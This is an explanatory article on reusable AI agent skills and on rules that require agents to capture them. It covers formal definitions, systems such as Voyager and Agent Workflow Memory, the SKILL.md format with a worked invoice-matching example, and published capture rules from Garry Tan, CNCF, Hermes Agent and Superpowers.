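# Requiring AI agents to capture a reusable skill before they perform a task: arguments, evidence and risks

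## What is an agent skill, and what would a rule to capture one first require?

An agent skill is a saved procedure that an AI agent can load whenever a certain kind of task comes up. It is usually a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, and it outlasts the conversation that produced it. People write most skills, but agents can also write their own. Some designers now require an agent that faces recurring work to capture its method, meaning save it as a skill, before it does the work or before the work counts as finished. This rule has no settled name, but "mandatory capture" describes it well enough.

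### Agents, harnesses and skills

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a command but needs other software to run it. That software, called the harness, calls the model in a loop, runs the commands, returns the results to the model and ends the loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) repeats the usual shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop and call the model's instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold", while the makers of products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. The broader sense is more useful for discussing skills, which depend on both the loop and the scaffold.

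Suppose a company has an agent match supplier invoices to bank payments each month. The agent gets about 200 invoices and a file exported from the bank. It must list which payment settled which invoice and set aside anything unexplained for the bookkeeper. The model interprets the invoices, while the harness opens the files, runs any script the model writes and saves the list. One payment may cover three invoices, and a payment abroad may exceed the invoice by the bank's fee. One supplier, Brightwater, holds its bank account under the name Delta Holdings. The agent works all this out in the first month. If it doesn't save what it learned, it has to work it out again the next month, and may do so differently. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of variance, because an agent that rebuilds a long procedure on every run will sometimes skip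 a step or stop too early, even when the model could do each step.

A skill should make the rebuilding unnecessary. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how much skills help agents, defines a skill as a reusable package of files that holds a procedure for a class of tasks. The package must contain an instruction file named SKILL.md and may add scripts, templates, reference files or worked examples. Under this definition, instructions that would work on any month's payments are a skill, but a note that payment 8841 settled invoice 203 is not, because it only records the answer to one task. In *Thin Harness, Fat Skills* (2026), Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator compares a skill file to a function in a program. The procedure stays fixed and the user supplies the particulars, which for the invoices would be the month, the folder and the bank file.

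Besides a list of steps, a good skill includes what Zhou, Chai and colleagues describe as rules of thumb for choosing how to proceed and limits on what counts as acceptable. The invoice skill might have the agent match exact amounts first, then look for combined payments. A rule of thumb might be to treat an excess of a few euros on a foreign payment as a bank fee, and a limit might forbid marking an invoice as paid on a guess.

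Skills accumulate in a skill library, which *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes as a collection with some way to retrieve or combine them. The agent normally sees only each skill's name and short description until a task calls for the full text. In the open Agent Skills format, this is called progressive disclosure.

### A formal definition

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), give the most exact definition in the field. They write a skill as a tuple of four parts:

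S = (C, π, T, R)

Let O be the set of things the agent can observe, G its possible goals, A the basic actions it can take, H the history of its observations and actions so far, and Σ the skill library. The parts are as follows.

- C : O × G → {0, 1} is the applicability condition. It takes the current observation and the goal, and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not. For the invoice skill it returns 1 when the goal is to match payments and a bank file is present.
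- π : O × H → A ∪ Σ is the executable policy. Given the current observation and the history, it yields the next move, which is either a basic action or a call to another skill. It may consist of plain-language instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture.
- T : O × H × G → {0, 1} is the termination condition. It returns 1 when the skill has run its course, successfully or not: every invoice now has a payment or a place on the bookkeeper's list.
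- R = (name, params, returns) is the callable interface, meaning the name by which an agent or another program calls the skill, the inputs it needs and the form of its result.

Jiang and colleagues justify the four parts by describing what fails without each one. Without C, the policy cannot be selected automatically for the right task. Without T, whatever called the skill has no signal to resume. Without R, the knowledge exists but no program can call it, and without π the skill is only a label with nothing to carry out. The scheme is based on "options" in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. An option has a set of starting conditions, a policy and a stopping condition, which correspond to C, π and T. Jiang and colleagues add R because agents and other programs call skills explicitly, whereas a higher-level policy picks options implicitly.

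Few real skills contain four separate functions. In an ordinary SKILL.md file, C is a sentence of description that the model compares with the task, and T may be a closing line of the instructions or may be missing. Jiang and colleagues allow for this, since C can be a score with a threshold and the surrounding software can supply both C and T. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill in terms closer to the folder on disk, as a tuple (M, R, C). M is the main instruction document, R now stands for auxiliary resources such as scripts and templates, and C again covers the conditions of use. The tuple has no separate element for stopping; how to judge when a task is complete is part of the know-how that the package as a whole should hold.

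The difference between the two definitions matters for any rule that requires capture, because an agent can meet a demand for a file by writing M alone. If the description is vague, no later task will trigger the skill, and if the instructions never define "done", an agent that follows them may stop too early or run on. A file with these flaws would still satisfy the rule, but it would hardly count as a skill under the stricter definition.

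The word "skill" also covers more than folders. Li finds that recent papers use it for six kinds of thing: executable programs, plain-language lessons, SKILL.md packages, small sets of additional model weights, records of past runs, and mere labels for what an agent can do. Capture rules mostly call for folders of prose, and a result about a library of tested code functions may not hold for them.

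### Tools, plans and memories

A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as reading a file or querying a database. The agent that matches invoices needs a tool to open the bank file, but the tool doesn't determine when to open the file or what to do if a column is missing. Jiang and colleagues compare the difference between a tool and a skill to the difference between a system call and a library routine. Hugging Face cautions that frameworks draw the boundary in different places.

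A plan breaks the current task into steps, such as loading the invoices and payments, matching the amounts, and listing whatever doesn't match. A written skill can look exactly the same, but it stays in the library with a name and a condition for its use, whereas the agent loses the plan after the session.

Episodic memory is a record of past events, such as "In March, the payment to Delta Holdings settled Brightwater's invoice." A skill is a procedure, which might include the line "If a payee matches no supplier, check the list of account names before flagging the payment." Zhou, Chai and colleagues treat memory as the evidence from which a skill can come, and a skill begins when some of that evidence becomes explicit procedure.

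An agent that writes a skill before trying the task has no evidence of its own that the skill works. It has only the request, any documents that came with it, and the model's general knowledge, so it is essentially saving a plan in the format of a skill. The plan may still be useful, since a model knows a fair amount about bookkeeping, but it is untested, unlike a procedure that has already worked on a month of real invoices.

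### The versions of the rule

The strictest version of the rule requires the agent to write the skill before its first attempt at the task. Zhou, Wang and colleagues call such skills "task-derived" because the agent builds them from the task's requirements, and contrast them with "experience-derived" skills, which come from past runs. In one of the setups Li and colleagues tested, the agent first writes its own skills and then has to solve the task with only those. Under this version, the invoice agent would write and save a matching procedure before it matched any payments. The procedure would surely cover exact amounts and might cover combined payments, but the agent could not know about Delta Holdings unless somebody had written that down. The rule alone also doesn't require the agent to correct the skill once it finds out.

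In another version, the agent does the task by hand, then saves the skill before automating it. Tan's rule, recorded in *Thin Harness, Fat Skills*, covers any request that will come up again. The agent does three to ten items manually and shows the user the output. If the user approves, it writes the procedure into a skill file, and schedules the job if it should run by itself. The test is "If I have to ask you twice, you failed." According to *fat skills fat code thin harness*, Tan wrote this for OpenClaw, a personal agent. The invoice agent would match perhaps ten invoices and show them to the bookkeeper, who would point out that Delta Holdings is Brightwater. It would then save the skill before matching the other 190 and scheduling the job for the end of each month. Mistral AI's *create first skill* advises users of its agent to follow much the same order: run a real task, refine the approach,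 then ask the agent to draft a skill from it.

Capture can also come at the end, as a condition of finishing. CNCF's *Skill Improvement Mandate*, a set of instructions for agents that work on a repository of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, requires every session to produce both the work and the lessons a future agent should take from it. The agent must submit the skill update together with the work. It should leave out one-off notes, things any developer knows and temporary conditions, and should create a new skill file only when no existing one fits. Under this rule, the invoice agent would match all 200 invoices, write the skill, and only then report the job as done. In the second month it would add whatever was new, such as a discount for early payment.

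That version runs into difficulty if the third month brings nothing new to learn. The first item on the mandate's checklist is whether the agent discovered a workaround, pattern or convention, and the task counts as unfinished while any item is unchecked. An agent that followed the checklist literally would have to invent a lesson, although the list of things to leave out suggests that it shouldn't. Many of the mandate's model entries are also facts rather than procedures, such as the rule that every blog author must appear in a certain file, so "capture" here includes some of what researchers would call memory.

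A fourth rule, which often accompanies these, requires agents to use existing skills rather than capture new ones. Tessl's *using-superpowers*, a copy of a skill from a public repository, requires an agent to invoke a skill if there is even a 1% chance that it applies, and to do so before any other action, including asking clarifying questions. This rule would require nothing of the invoice agent in the first month, when the library has no invoice skill. In the fifth month, the agent would have to load the skill before even asking which month to process. A designer can impose both kinds of rule, one to fill the library and one to make the agent use it, but evidence that agents benefit from using good skills doesn't show that they should be required to write them.

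### What the rule turns on

Whether capturing a skill is worthwhile depends first on whether it will be used again. Invoice matching recurs every month, but sorting out the accounts after an office move probably never will, so a skill for it would take effort to write and then sit unused in the library. Somebody has to judge which tasks will recur, and the earlier the rule requires capture, the less information they have for that judgment.

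Researchers usually judge whether a skill is any good by its pass rate, the share of attempts at a task that pass a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. The score reflects the model and the harness together, so the same skill may do better in one product than in another. To isolate the effect of skills, Li and colleagues compare the same agent on the same 87 tasks with no skill and with curated skills, which people with knowledge of the field wrote or vetted. For some agents they also test self-generated skills, which the agent writes for itself. They run each task three times under each condition, average the passes for each task, and then average across tasks.

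Differences between pass rates come in percentage points. An agent that rises from 40% to 50% has gained 10 percentage points, although it now passes a quarter more often than before. Li and colleagues also report a normalized gain,

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the pass rate without the skill and p₁ the rate with it, both as fractions. It measures how much of the room for improvement the skill has closed, which in this example is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%.

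An average success rate can make an agent look more reliable than it is at a job it repeats every month. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that passes 75% of its trials, which passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. If each month's result is independent of the last, the agent would succeed in all twelve months of a year only about 3% of the time. A saved skill weakens that assumption, because a sound procedure can make success steadier and a mistake in the file will tend to recur every month.

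It therefore matters whether anyone checks the skill. Suppose the file contains the line "if no payment matches, choose the nearest amount". The agent would leave no invoice unmatched, and the bookkeeper might well take that for success. Versions of the rule differ in what the user reviews. Mistral AI has its agent propose a draft skill for review. Under Tan's rule, the user approves the output and the agent writes the file afterwards, so the bookkeeper would have checked ten matched invoices but not the instructions the agent will follow for the other 190.

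## How do agents create, store and reuse skills?

An agent creates a skill by writing down a procedure that it knows, has read about or has just carried out. A well-designed system tests each draft before adding it to the library and revises the skill if it fails in use. Jiang and colleagues divide this life cycle into seven stages and Li into eight. In both accounts, a skill that fails late in the cycle returns to an earlier stage.

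### How the designs developed

Reinforcement learning had a formal account of reusable courses of action long before language models. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, an agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward and arrives in a new state, one step at a time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added options, which are courses of action that can last for many steps. An option is a triple

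o = ⟨I, π, β⟩

where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and β(s) is the probability of stopping on arrival in state s. An agent whose current state is in I can select the option. It then draws an action from π, observes the new state, and either stops, with probability β, or draws another action. In their example, an option for opening a door can start wherever a door is present. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops once the door is open.

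A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way. A stopping rule that depends only on the current state can't count steps, so Sutton and colleagues also allow options that depend on everything that has happened since they began. The invoice skill would need this kind of rule to stop after three failed attempts to read the bank file. Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting an option partway through.

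Sutton and colleagues mostly assumed that somebody had already supplied the options. Later researchers took up "option discovery", which *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes as finding useful options in the agent's own stream of experience. Researchers still use the framework. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies it to safer reinforcement learning, and *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies it to language models made up of many sub-networks. An agent skill differs from a classical option mainly because it is a separate object. As Li points out, people can read it, edit it after deployment, keep it out of a library and share it with other agents.

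Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stored its skills as JavaScript functions (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed a task within the agent's reach, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a function to do it. The harness ran the function and returned any errors and feedback from the game, such as a message that two planks were missing. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete and, if it wasn't, suggested what to change. The harness saved the function once this judge confirmed success. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, it moved on to another task.

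The harness stored each function in the library with an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts have similar numbers. When a new task came up, a cheaper model made a rough suggestion for solving it. The harness fetched the five functions whose descriptions were closest to that suggestion and the current state of the game. GPT-4 could call these in the next function it wrote, so later skills built on earlier ones.

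Wang and colleagues found that without the judge, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. The judge also determined when the agent retried a task or moved on, so bad skills in the library may account for only part of that loss. It made mistakes too, such as not recognising spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. To test the library, they put the agent in a new world and ran each of four unfamiliar tasks three times. With the library, the agent succeeded in all 12 runs, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting depending on the task. Without it, the agent still succeeded in 11 runs but needed 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly saved effort on these tasks. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in none of its 12 runs alone and in four with Voyager's skills.

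Wang and colleagues' agent, Voyager, worked from text and could not see the game. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extends it with other kinds of input. Li describes other successors that apply the method outside games, turning successful sessions on websites and phones into tested programs. Li also notes that Voyager could add and refine skills but could not merge or remove them, which becomes a problem as a library grows.

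The same year, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, split the work between two models. They gave GPT-4 three solved examples of a task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and asked it to write a general Python function that would solve all three. GPT-4 then wrote tests from three further examples. The harness gave the function and tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that cost less than a fifteenth as much per call. The tests also served as examples of how to turn a question into a function call. Cai and colleagues call the function a tool, but it is also a skill, since a model wrote it and saved it for a class of tasks.

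The weaker model's accuracy at scheduling meetings rose from 18.9% to 100%. On a puzzle about the order of five objects, it rose from 66.4% to 79.7%, still below the 88.8% that GPT-4 reached by reasoning without the function. The tests did little to improve the functions. Error messages led GPT-4 to correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials, and after a failed test it could change only the test's function call, not the function itself. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write the functions, it failed all five attempts on three of the six tasks. Cai and colleagues attribute this mainly to functions that worked only on the examples.

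Cai and colleagues also added a third model, the dispatcher, to handle a mixed stream of requests. It checks whether a saved function fits the new request. If none does, a strong model or a person solves the case, and the system saves the case until it has enough similar ones to build a function. They left upgrading existing functions to future work, and later systems have taken it up. SkillOpt, which Li describes, improves a skill file through small additions, deletions and replacements, and checks them against tasks set aside for testing.

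A year later, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, extracted skills from records of completed tasks. Their agent carried out tasks on websites, and a model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. A model then extracted "workflows" from the successful attempts, which are sub-tasks likely to come up again, and replaced the specific details with variables. An order for dry cat food would yield a workflow for finding a product, with a variable in place of "dry cat food". The harness added the workflows to the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same site. The agent could extend them, so "find a place by its name" became the first part of "get the zip code of a place".

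On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, this agent completed 35.5%. The best published agent without human-written guidance completed 23.5%, and one with 14 workflows written by experts completed 33.0%. Many WebArena tasks are variations on a template, which could make reuse look more valuable than it is. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a subset with one task per template, where the agent completed 33.2%, against 20.5% for a comparable agent without workflows. The judge was again the weak point, because it could mark a failed attempt as a success and so leave a faulty workflow in memory.

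*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Agent Workflow Memory learns nothing from failures. Its successor ReasoningBank also draws lessons from attempts that the agent itself judged to have failed. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reports that Memp, another successor, revises its stored procedures as new evidence comes in.

In all three of these language-model systems, the harness saves skills automatically, so the model can't skip the step. This is quite close to mandatory capture, but only to the versions that require it after some work, so none of the three supports a rule to save a skill before the first attempt. Agent Workflow Memory saves skills after a task is completed. The tool-making system first needs a few solved examples, much like Garry Tan's rule of doing three to ten items by hand. Voyager writes its function before acting, but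 saves it only once it has worked.

### The SKILL.md format and progressive disclosure

Most current agents store skills as folders in the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard. Each folder contains a SKILL.md file that starts with a name and a description, followed by the instructions. *Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills* (Nigam and Saboo, 2026), which covers Google's Agent Development Kit, reports that more than 40 products have adopted the format. It recommends a name of at most 64 characters, a description of under 1,024 characters and a SKILL.md file of under 500 lines, with longer material in reference files.

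A SKILL.md for the invoice task might look like this:

```
---
name: match-invoices
description: Matches supplier invoices to bank payments for one
  month. Use when the user has a folder of invoices and a bank
  export and wants to know which invoices have been paid.
---

Inputs: month, invoice folder, bank export.

1. Read the bank export with scripts/load_bank.py. If a column
   is missing, stop and ask the user.
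2. Look up each payee in references/account-names.md. Some
   suppliers use another name (Delta Holdings is Brightwater).
3. Match payments to invoices with the same supplier and amount.
4. For each payment left over, look for open invoices from that
   supplier that add up to it.
5. On foreign payments, treat an excess of up to 5 euros as a
   bank fee.
6. Put everything else on the bookkeeper's list. Never mark an
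   invoice as paid on a guess.

Done when every invoice has a payment or a line on the
bookkeeper's list, and no payment is left unexplained or unlisted.
```

The file covers all four parts of Jiang and colleagues' definition, with the last paragraph as the stopping condition.

Under progressive disclosure, the agent first loads this skill's name and description, then the rest of SKILL.md, and finally the list of account names when it reaches step 2. Nigam and Saboo estimate that the name and description take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word) and the instructions under 5,000, while resources take up space only as needed. In their example, an agent with ten skills starts each call with about 1,000 tokens of descriptions, instead of the 10,000 needed to load all the instructions.

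That 90% saving applies before the agent loads any skills, since a skill's full text counts once the agent loads it. The list of descriptions also grows with the library. At 100 tokens each, the descriptions of 500 skills would take up 50,000 tokens before the agent had opened any of them, so requiring agents to save many skills would increase token use even if nobody used those skills.

### The invoice skill from trigger to revision

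Before capturing a skill, an agent must decide that the task will recur. It may base this on a user's remark that the job is monthly, on similar past cases, or only on a standing rule. It must also decide how wide a class of tasks the skill should cover. A bookkeeping skill that is too narrow will work only for March or only for one bank, while one that is too broad will amount to general advice. Jiang and colleagues consider it an open question how agents can find these boundaries without human-defined tasks or clear signs of success.

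An agent can draft a skill from its own knowledge. Nigam and Saboo describe a "skill factory", a skill for writing other skills. On request, the agent reads the format's specification and an example, then writes a SKILL.md file. The file should follow the format, but its instructions are still untested. Nigam and Saboo recommend that a person review the file and that developers test it before deployment.

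Documents can supply some of what the model doesn't know. Li lists systems that build skills from code repositories and collections of texts. For instance, the company's bookkeeping manual might give the 5-euro limit, but it might also be out of date or omit Brightwater's other name because everyone in the office knows it.

*Workflow-to-Skill* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) matches parts of a record of completed work to parts of a skill. The user's request shows when the skill applies, the agent's actions show the order of steps, and its stated reasons show how it made decisions. Failed or rejected attempts show the skill's limits, and the final answer shows what the output should look like.

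Zhang and colleagues argue that turning such records into a skill differs from summarising them. A summary keeps what is prominent, and may drop a rare check or merge two branches that need different treatment. A draft can also include a rule that the records don't support. Their method therefore marks whatever the records don't show as unobserved. If the first month had no refunds, the draft should mark refunds as unobserved rather than supply a plausible rule.

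The test applies the draft skill to cases with known answers. The bookkeeper could check 40 of the first month's invoices, and an agent with no memory of the original session could then match the same 40 using only the skill. Depending on the result, the system can admit the skill, admit it on trial or reject it. Li considers this the most important boundary in the life cycle, because agents can easily produce plausible drafts. The test can still mislead if the cases are too similar, since 40 domestic invoices would not test the rule about foreign fees.

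Once the skill passes, the harness stores the folder and adds its description to the list that agents see. It should also record why the skill was admitted. Ordinary version control shows who changed a file and when, but Li points out that it doesn't show which run or test justified the change. Without that record, nobody can tell a year later whether the 5-euro limit came from the bookkeeper or from a guess. Duplicates can also cause problems if another session saves a "reconcile-payments" skill with a different limit.

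In April, the agent compares the new request with the skill descriptions and loads the skill that fits. It should easily find the right skill when asked to match April's invoices, but it might miss it when asked to "close the books for April", even though that job includes matching invoices.

To run the skill, the agent needs the instructions, April's files and permission to use them. The model reads the instructions and decides what to do, while the harness runs the script, ideally in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a faulty program can do. The agent may skip a step, or the script may fail because the bank has renamed a column. The instructions may also conflict with the script, for example by allowing 5 euros for fees where the script allows 10. Jiang and colleagues warn that the agent then has to choose between them and may not make the same choice every time.

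Failed runs and the bookkeeper's corrections prompt revision, which either produces a new version of the skill or removes it. Suppose the bank raises its foreign fee to 8 euros in May. The file is still valid, but the agent now sends every foreign payment to the bookkeeper. Raising the limit fixes that, although small overpayments may then pass as fees. One way to catch such side effects is to make changes provisional. Li describes PSN, a system that reorganises its skill library and undoes a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

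### Prose, code and step graphs

Code leaves the agent the least to decide. A program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so a script that searches for invoices adding up to a payment will work the same way every month, and developers can test it like any other software. But it can't respond to anything its author didn't foresee. Wang and colleagues ran into this when they turned some of their web workflows into functions that ran a fixed sequence of actions. When a user types "New York" into a flight-booking site, the site may offer a list of nearby airports. The function continued without reading the list, so it had no basis for choosing an airport.

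An agent following instructions written in prose can look at the list and pick an airport, or work out that a renamed column still holds the payment amounts. The same freedom means it can read "a few euros" as three in one month and ten in the next. A bookkeeper can easily read and correct prose, but ordinary software tests don't apply to it. The level of detail also matters. Jiang and colleagues note that an instruction to fill in the departure field will survive a website redesign better than one to click an element with a particular identifier.

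Cai and colleagues' experiments show that code can have a large advantage over prose when a task has exact rules. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either the Python function or reasoning that GPT-4 had written out in words. On the puzzle about five objects, the weaker model scored 79.7% with the function and 36.8% with the written reasoning. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, it scored 99.6% with the function and 63.2% with the written reasoning. The comparison favours code somewhat, because these puzzles suit a program and the prose was worked reasoning rather than general instructions.

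Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between text and code workflows on Mind2Web, another set of web tasks. The agent got 45.1% of steps right when the actions in its workflows were written as code and 45.4% when they were written as sentences. Whole-task success was low in both cases, at 4.8% with code and 3.6% with sentences. Code makes behaviour exact only when the harness runs it, as in Cai and colleagues' system. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model read the code as guidance and still chose each action itself.

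A step graph is a compromise between the two. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a set of steps joined by directed links that show which step can follow which. Each step has a goal and rules for making decisions, and may have its own tools and checks. For the invoices, a graph could lead from exact matches to combined payments, then to foreign fees, then to the bookkeeper's list. It would fix the order of the steps but leave the model to interpret each one. A program could check the graph for missing links or dead ends, which is hard to do with a page of prose. But a new kind of case may require a new branch, and Li cautions that when skills depend on one another, a bad change to the structure can break many of them.

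Zhang and colleagues used graphs to draft skills, then wrote them out as ordinary instructions. They tried to reconstruct 70 existing skills from records of their use, and scored how closely an agent with the reconstructed skill behaved like one with the original. Their method averaged 0.503, compared with 0.455 for Anthropic's Skill Creator, which drafts a SKILL.md through a structured interview. On workflows that relied on tools but had no explicit decision rules, their method scored lower than Skill Creator, at 0.480 against 0.550. These results suggest that graphs help modestly with drafting, but they don't show how well agents perform when the harness enforces the graph during the task.

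A SKILL.md package can combine these forms. In the invoice example, a script handles the bank file and prose covers the judgement about fees. The agent can write and test the script as soon as it has a bank file, before matching any invoices, but it can test the fee rule only on payments whose invoices are already known.

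## Which systems call for capture, at what moment, and why?

Several published rules require agents to capture skills, but only after the agent has done at least part of the work. Other systems let an agent write a skill before trying the task, but leave that choice to the user.

### Garry Tan's rule against one-off work

Tan's rule requires capture once the user has approved a sample of three to ten items. The rule refers to "items" in *Thin Harness, Fat Skills* and "projects" in *fat skills fat code thin harness*, but the steps come in the same order. In a conference talk, *Every company should have a Brain*, Tan (2026) explained that waiting until the output is satisfactory means the saved skill includes the corrections that made it so. Tan's published instructions for scheduled jobs, in skills.sh's *cron-scheduler*, similarly require the agent to test every job on three to five items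 first.

Tan also describes a less formal habit of trying something new with an agent and, if the result is good, telling it to "skillify it" (Y Combinator's podcast *How To Build Superintelligence Inside Your Company*, 2026). One of these requests followed an hour spent getting two web services to work together, according to the blog gu-log's summary of an article Tan published in April 2026.

The agent then follows a file that Open Skill Index's *Gbrain skillify* reproduces from Tan's open-source project GBrain. It lists ten things a finished skill needs:

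1. a SKILL.md file
2. code for any steps that must be exact
3. tests of that code in isolation
4. tests against live services
5. tests of the model's answers
6. an entry in the "resolver", a list that matches users' requests to skills
7. a test that typical requests reach the right skill
8. a check for duplicate or unreachable skills
9. a test of the whole path from request to result
10. a filing rule, if the skill writes to the agent's long-term memory

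The agent writes the SKILL.md file first because the tests depend on it. The feature that the file describes already exists, so this isn't capture before the task.

The two practices differ in who starts the capture. The rule against one-off work is a standing instruction, so the agent itself has to recognise that a request will recur. With "skillify", the user decides when to save a skill and which method is worth saving.

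### The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's mandate

The CNCF mandate applies to every session, even if no one expects the task to recur. It requires no trial sample or approval before the agent writes. But the skill update and the work go into the same pull request, a proposed change to a repository that others can review before accepting it, so whoever reviews the work can also see the new instructions. Tan's rule against one-off work doesn't guarantee that reviewers will see both.

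Under the mandate, a lesson also belongs in the skill for the task where a later agent will need it, which may not be the task that produced it. In the mandate's sample submission, an agent adds a blog post and then adds new formatting checks to the skill for reviewing pull requests. If a lesson contradicts an existing skill, the agent must change that skill instead of adding a conflicting document.

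### Automatic capture in Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent, a general-purpose agent from the AI company Nous Research, saves skills without waiting for a command. Nous Research's *Skills System* explains that the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, asks the agent to record any workflow that isn't trivial. In practice this covers three situations:

- The agent has worked out a procedure of several steps that is worth repeating.
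- It has run into errors or dead ends and then found a way that works.
- The user has corrected its approach.

None of these triggers has a numerical threshold, so the agent judges what is trivial and what is worth repeating. A background review can also suggest or make changes after the agent has replied. By default nobody approves what the agent writes, though users can switch on an approval step.

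The correction trigger resembles Tan's rule but can fire earlier. Under Tan's rule, the bookkeeper in the invoice example would keep correcting the sample until it was right. Hermes Agent could save a skill after the first correction, when the bookkeeper has explained Delta Holdings but hasn't yet noticed a mistake about bank fees.

Under Nous Research's standards, a skill should contain general rules, each with a short reason, and leave out dates, issue numbers and the story of what went wrong. A program checks for some common faults, such as a file that reads like an incident log, and warns the agent but never blocks the change.

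Every night, an agent at Y Combinator reads employees' conversations with the company's agents. It looks for things those agents could have done better and for information that would have helped them from the start. The company uses the results to improve its shared skills.

### Skills written on request

Hermes Agent also has a /learn command that creates a skill whenever the user asks. The user can point it at the current conversation, a folder of documentation, a web page or a few typed notes. In one of Nous Research's examples, the user types the steps for filing an expense claim and the agent turns them into a skill. The agent need not have filed a claim before, but the user evidently has, so the skill is based on the user's experience.

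Google's skill factory can write a skill from less input. In Nigam and Saboo's example, a user asks for a skill for reviewing Python code for security flaws. The agent writes instructions on input validation, authentication and cryptography, with a format for reporting problems by severity. The user hasn't supplied a method or any code to review, so the content comes from the model's general knowledge.

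Nigam and Saboo describe this as an agent extending its own abilities without human intervention, but in their sample code they instruct the agent to write a new skill when asked and to print the file so that the user can save it.

### Compulsory use in Superpowers

Superpowers, Jesse Vincent's collection of skills for coding agents, requires agents to use existing skills before they begin any work, rather than to capture new ones. The copy of this rule on Tessl lets an agent ignore it if another agent has sent it to do a specific task, or if its user has explicitly told it to skip a skill. The copy also lets an agent disregard a skill that it has loaded but that proves wrong for the situation.

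The rule also lists twelve excuses an agent might make, with a reply to each. For example, if an agent reasons that it doesn't need to load a skill it remembers, the reply is that skills change, so it should read the current version. On Pi, one of the harnesses it supports, *Superpowers* inserts these instructions when a session starts and again after Pi condenses a long conversation, since the agent might otherwise lose them. The registry skills.sh lists about 271,000 installations of *using-superpowers*, so many developers have at least tried making skill use compulsory.

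| Rule or system | Trigger | Timing | Who decides | Status of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's rule against one-off work | A request that will recur | After 3–10 items | Agent judges recurrence; user approves the output | Required |
| Tan's "skillify" | User's command | After a result the user likes | User | Optional |
| CNCF mandate | Every session | After the work, before it counts as finished | Agent, within the mandate's categories | Required |
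| Hermes Agent, default | A workflow worth repeating, a dead end overcome or a correction | During or after the work | Agent | Automatic |
| Hermes Agent, /learn | User's command | Any time, including before a first attempt | User | Optional |
| Google's skill factory | Request for a new skill | Usually before the task | User | Optional |
| Superpowers | Any chance that a skill applies | Before any response | Agent, under a 1% threshold | None; use is required |

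None of these rules requires an agent to write a skill before its first attempt at a task. Both required forms of capture come after some work, and the two systems that can produce a skill beforehand do so only when a user asks. The strictest version of mandatory capture is therefore closer to the experiment by Li and colleagues than to these published rules.

### Reasons for requiring capture

The main argument for these rules is that agents otherwise keep rediscovering the same things. In one of the CNCF's examples, a LinkedIn address in the wrong form stops its website from building. An agent that finds this out by trial and error and doesn't record it leaves the next agent to break the build again. Tan makes a commercial version of the argument, which is that any company can rent the same model, but each company's procedures are its own. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* similarly promises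 an agent that becomes more capable the longer it runs.

Capture should also make results more consistent. Nous Research wants a skill to record both the steps and how the user likes the finished work to look. At Y Combinator, partners share a skill that helps start-ups describe what they do in two sentences, so the partners' advice should vary less.

Tan's favourite argument is that each mistake should need fixing only once. Gu-log recounts two failures from the same week. In the first, Tan asked for the date of a business trip to Singapore about ten years earlier. The agent searched the live calendar and email for five minutes before it tried the 3,146 local calendar files that contained the answer. In the second, the agent converted between time zones without using a program and got it wrong, so it said that Tan's next meeting was in 28 minutes instead of 88.

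The fixes for both failures move a step that must be exact from the model into code. After the first failure, the agent wrote a skill that sends all questions about past events to the local files, and it wrote a script that searches those files in under a tenth of a second. After the second, a new skill required the agent to run a clock script before making any claim about time.

These mistakes could still recur, although Gu-log calls a repeat "structurally impossible". The clock script already existed when the agent got the meeting time wrong, but the agent hadn't run it. The new skill is another instruction it could ignore. Tan seems to test for this. The time skill goes through 35 tests a day, and one fails the agent for working out the time itself, even if its answer is right.

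Moving steps into code also affects when to capture a skill. In its commentary on Tan's rule, *fat skills fat code thin harness*, Ray Data Co argues that code that starts to need judgement should become a skill, and a skill that has become fully predictable should become code. It adds that designers can't decide this division in advance and should base it on patterns of use. That is a good reason to wait for a few runs before capturing a skill. Some exact steps, such as adding up payments, are obvious from the start, but a step that looks mechanical may turn out to have exceptions.

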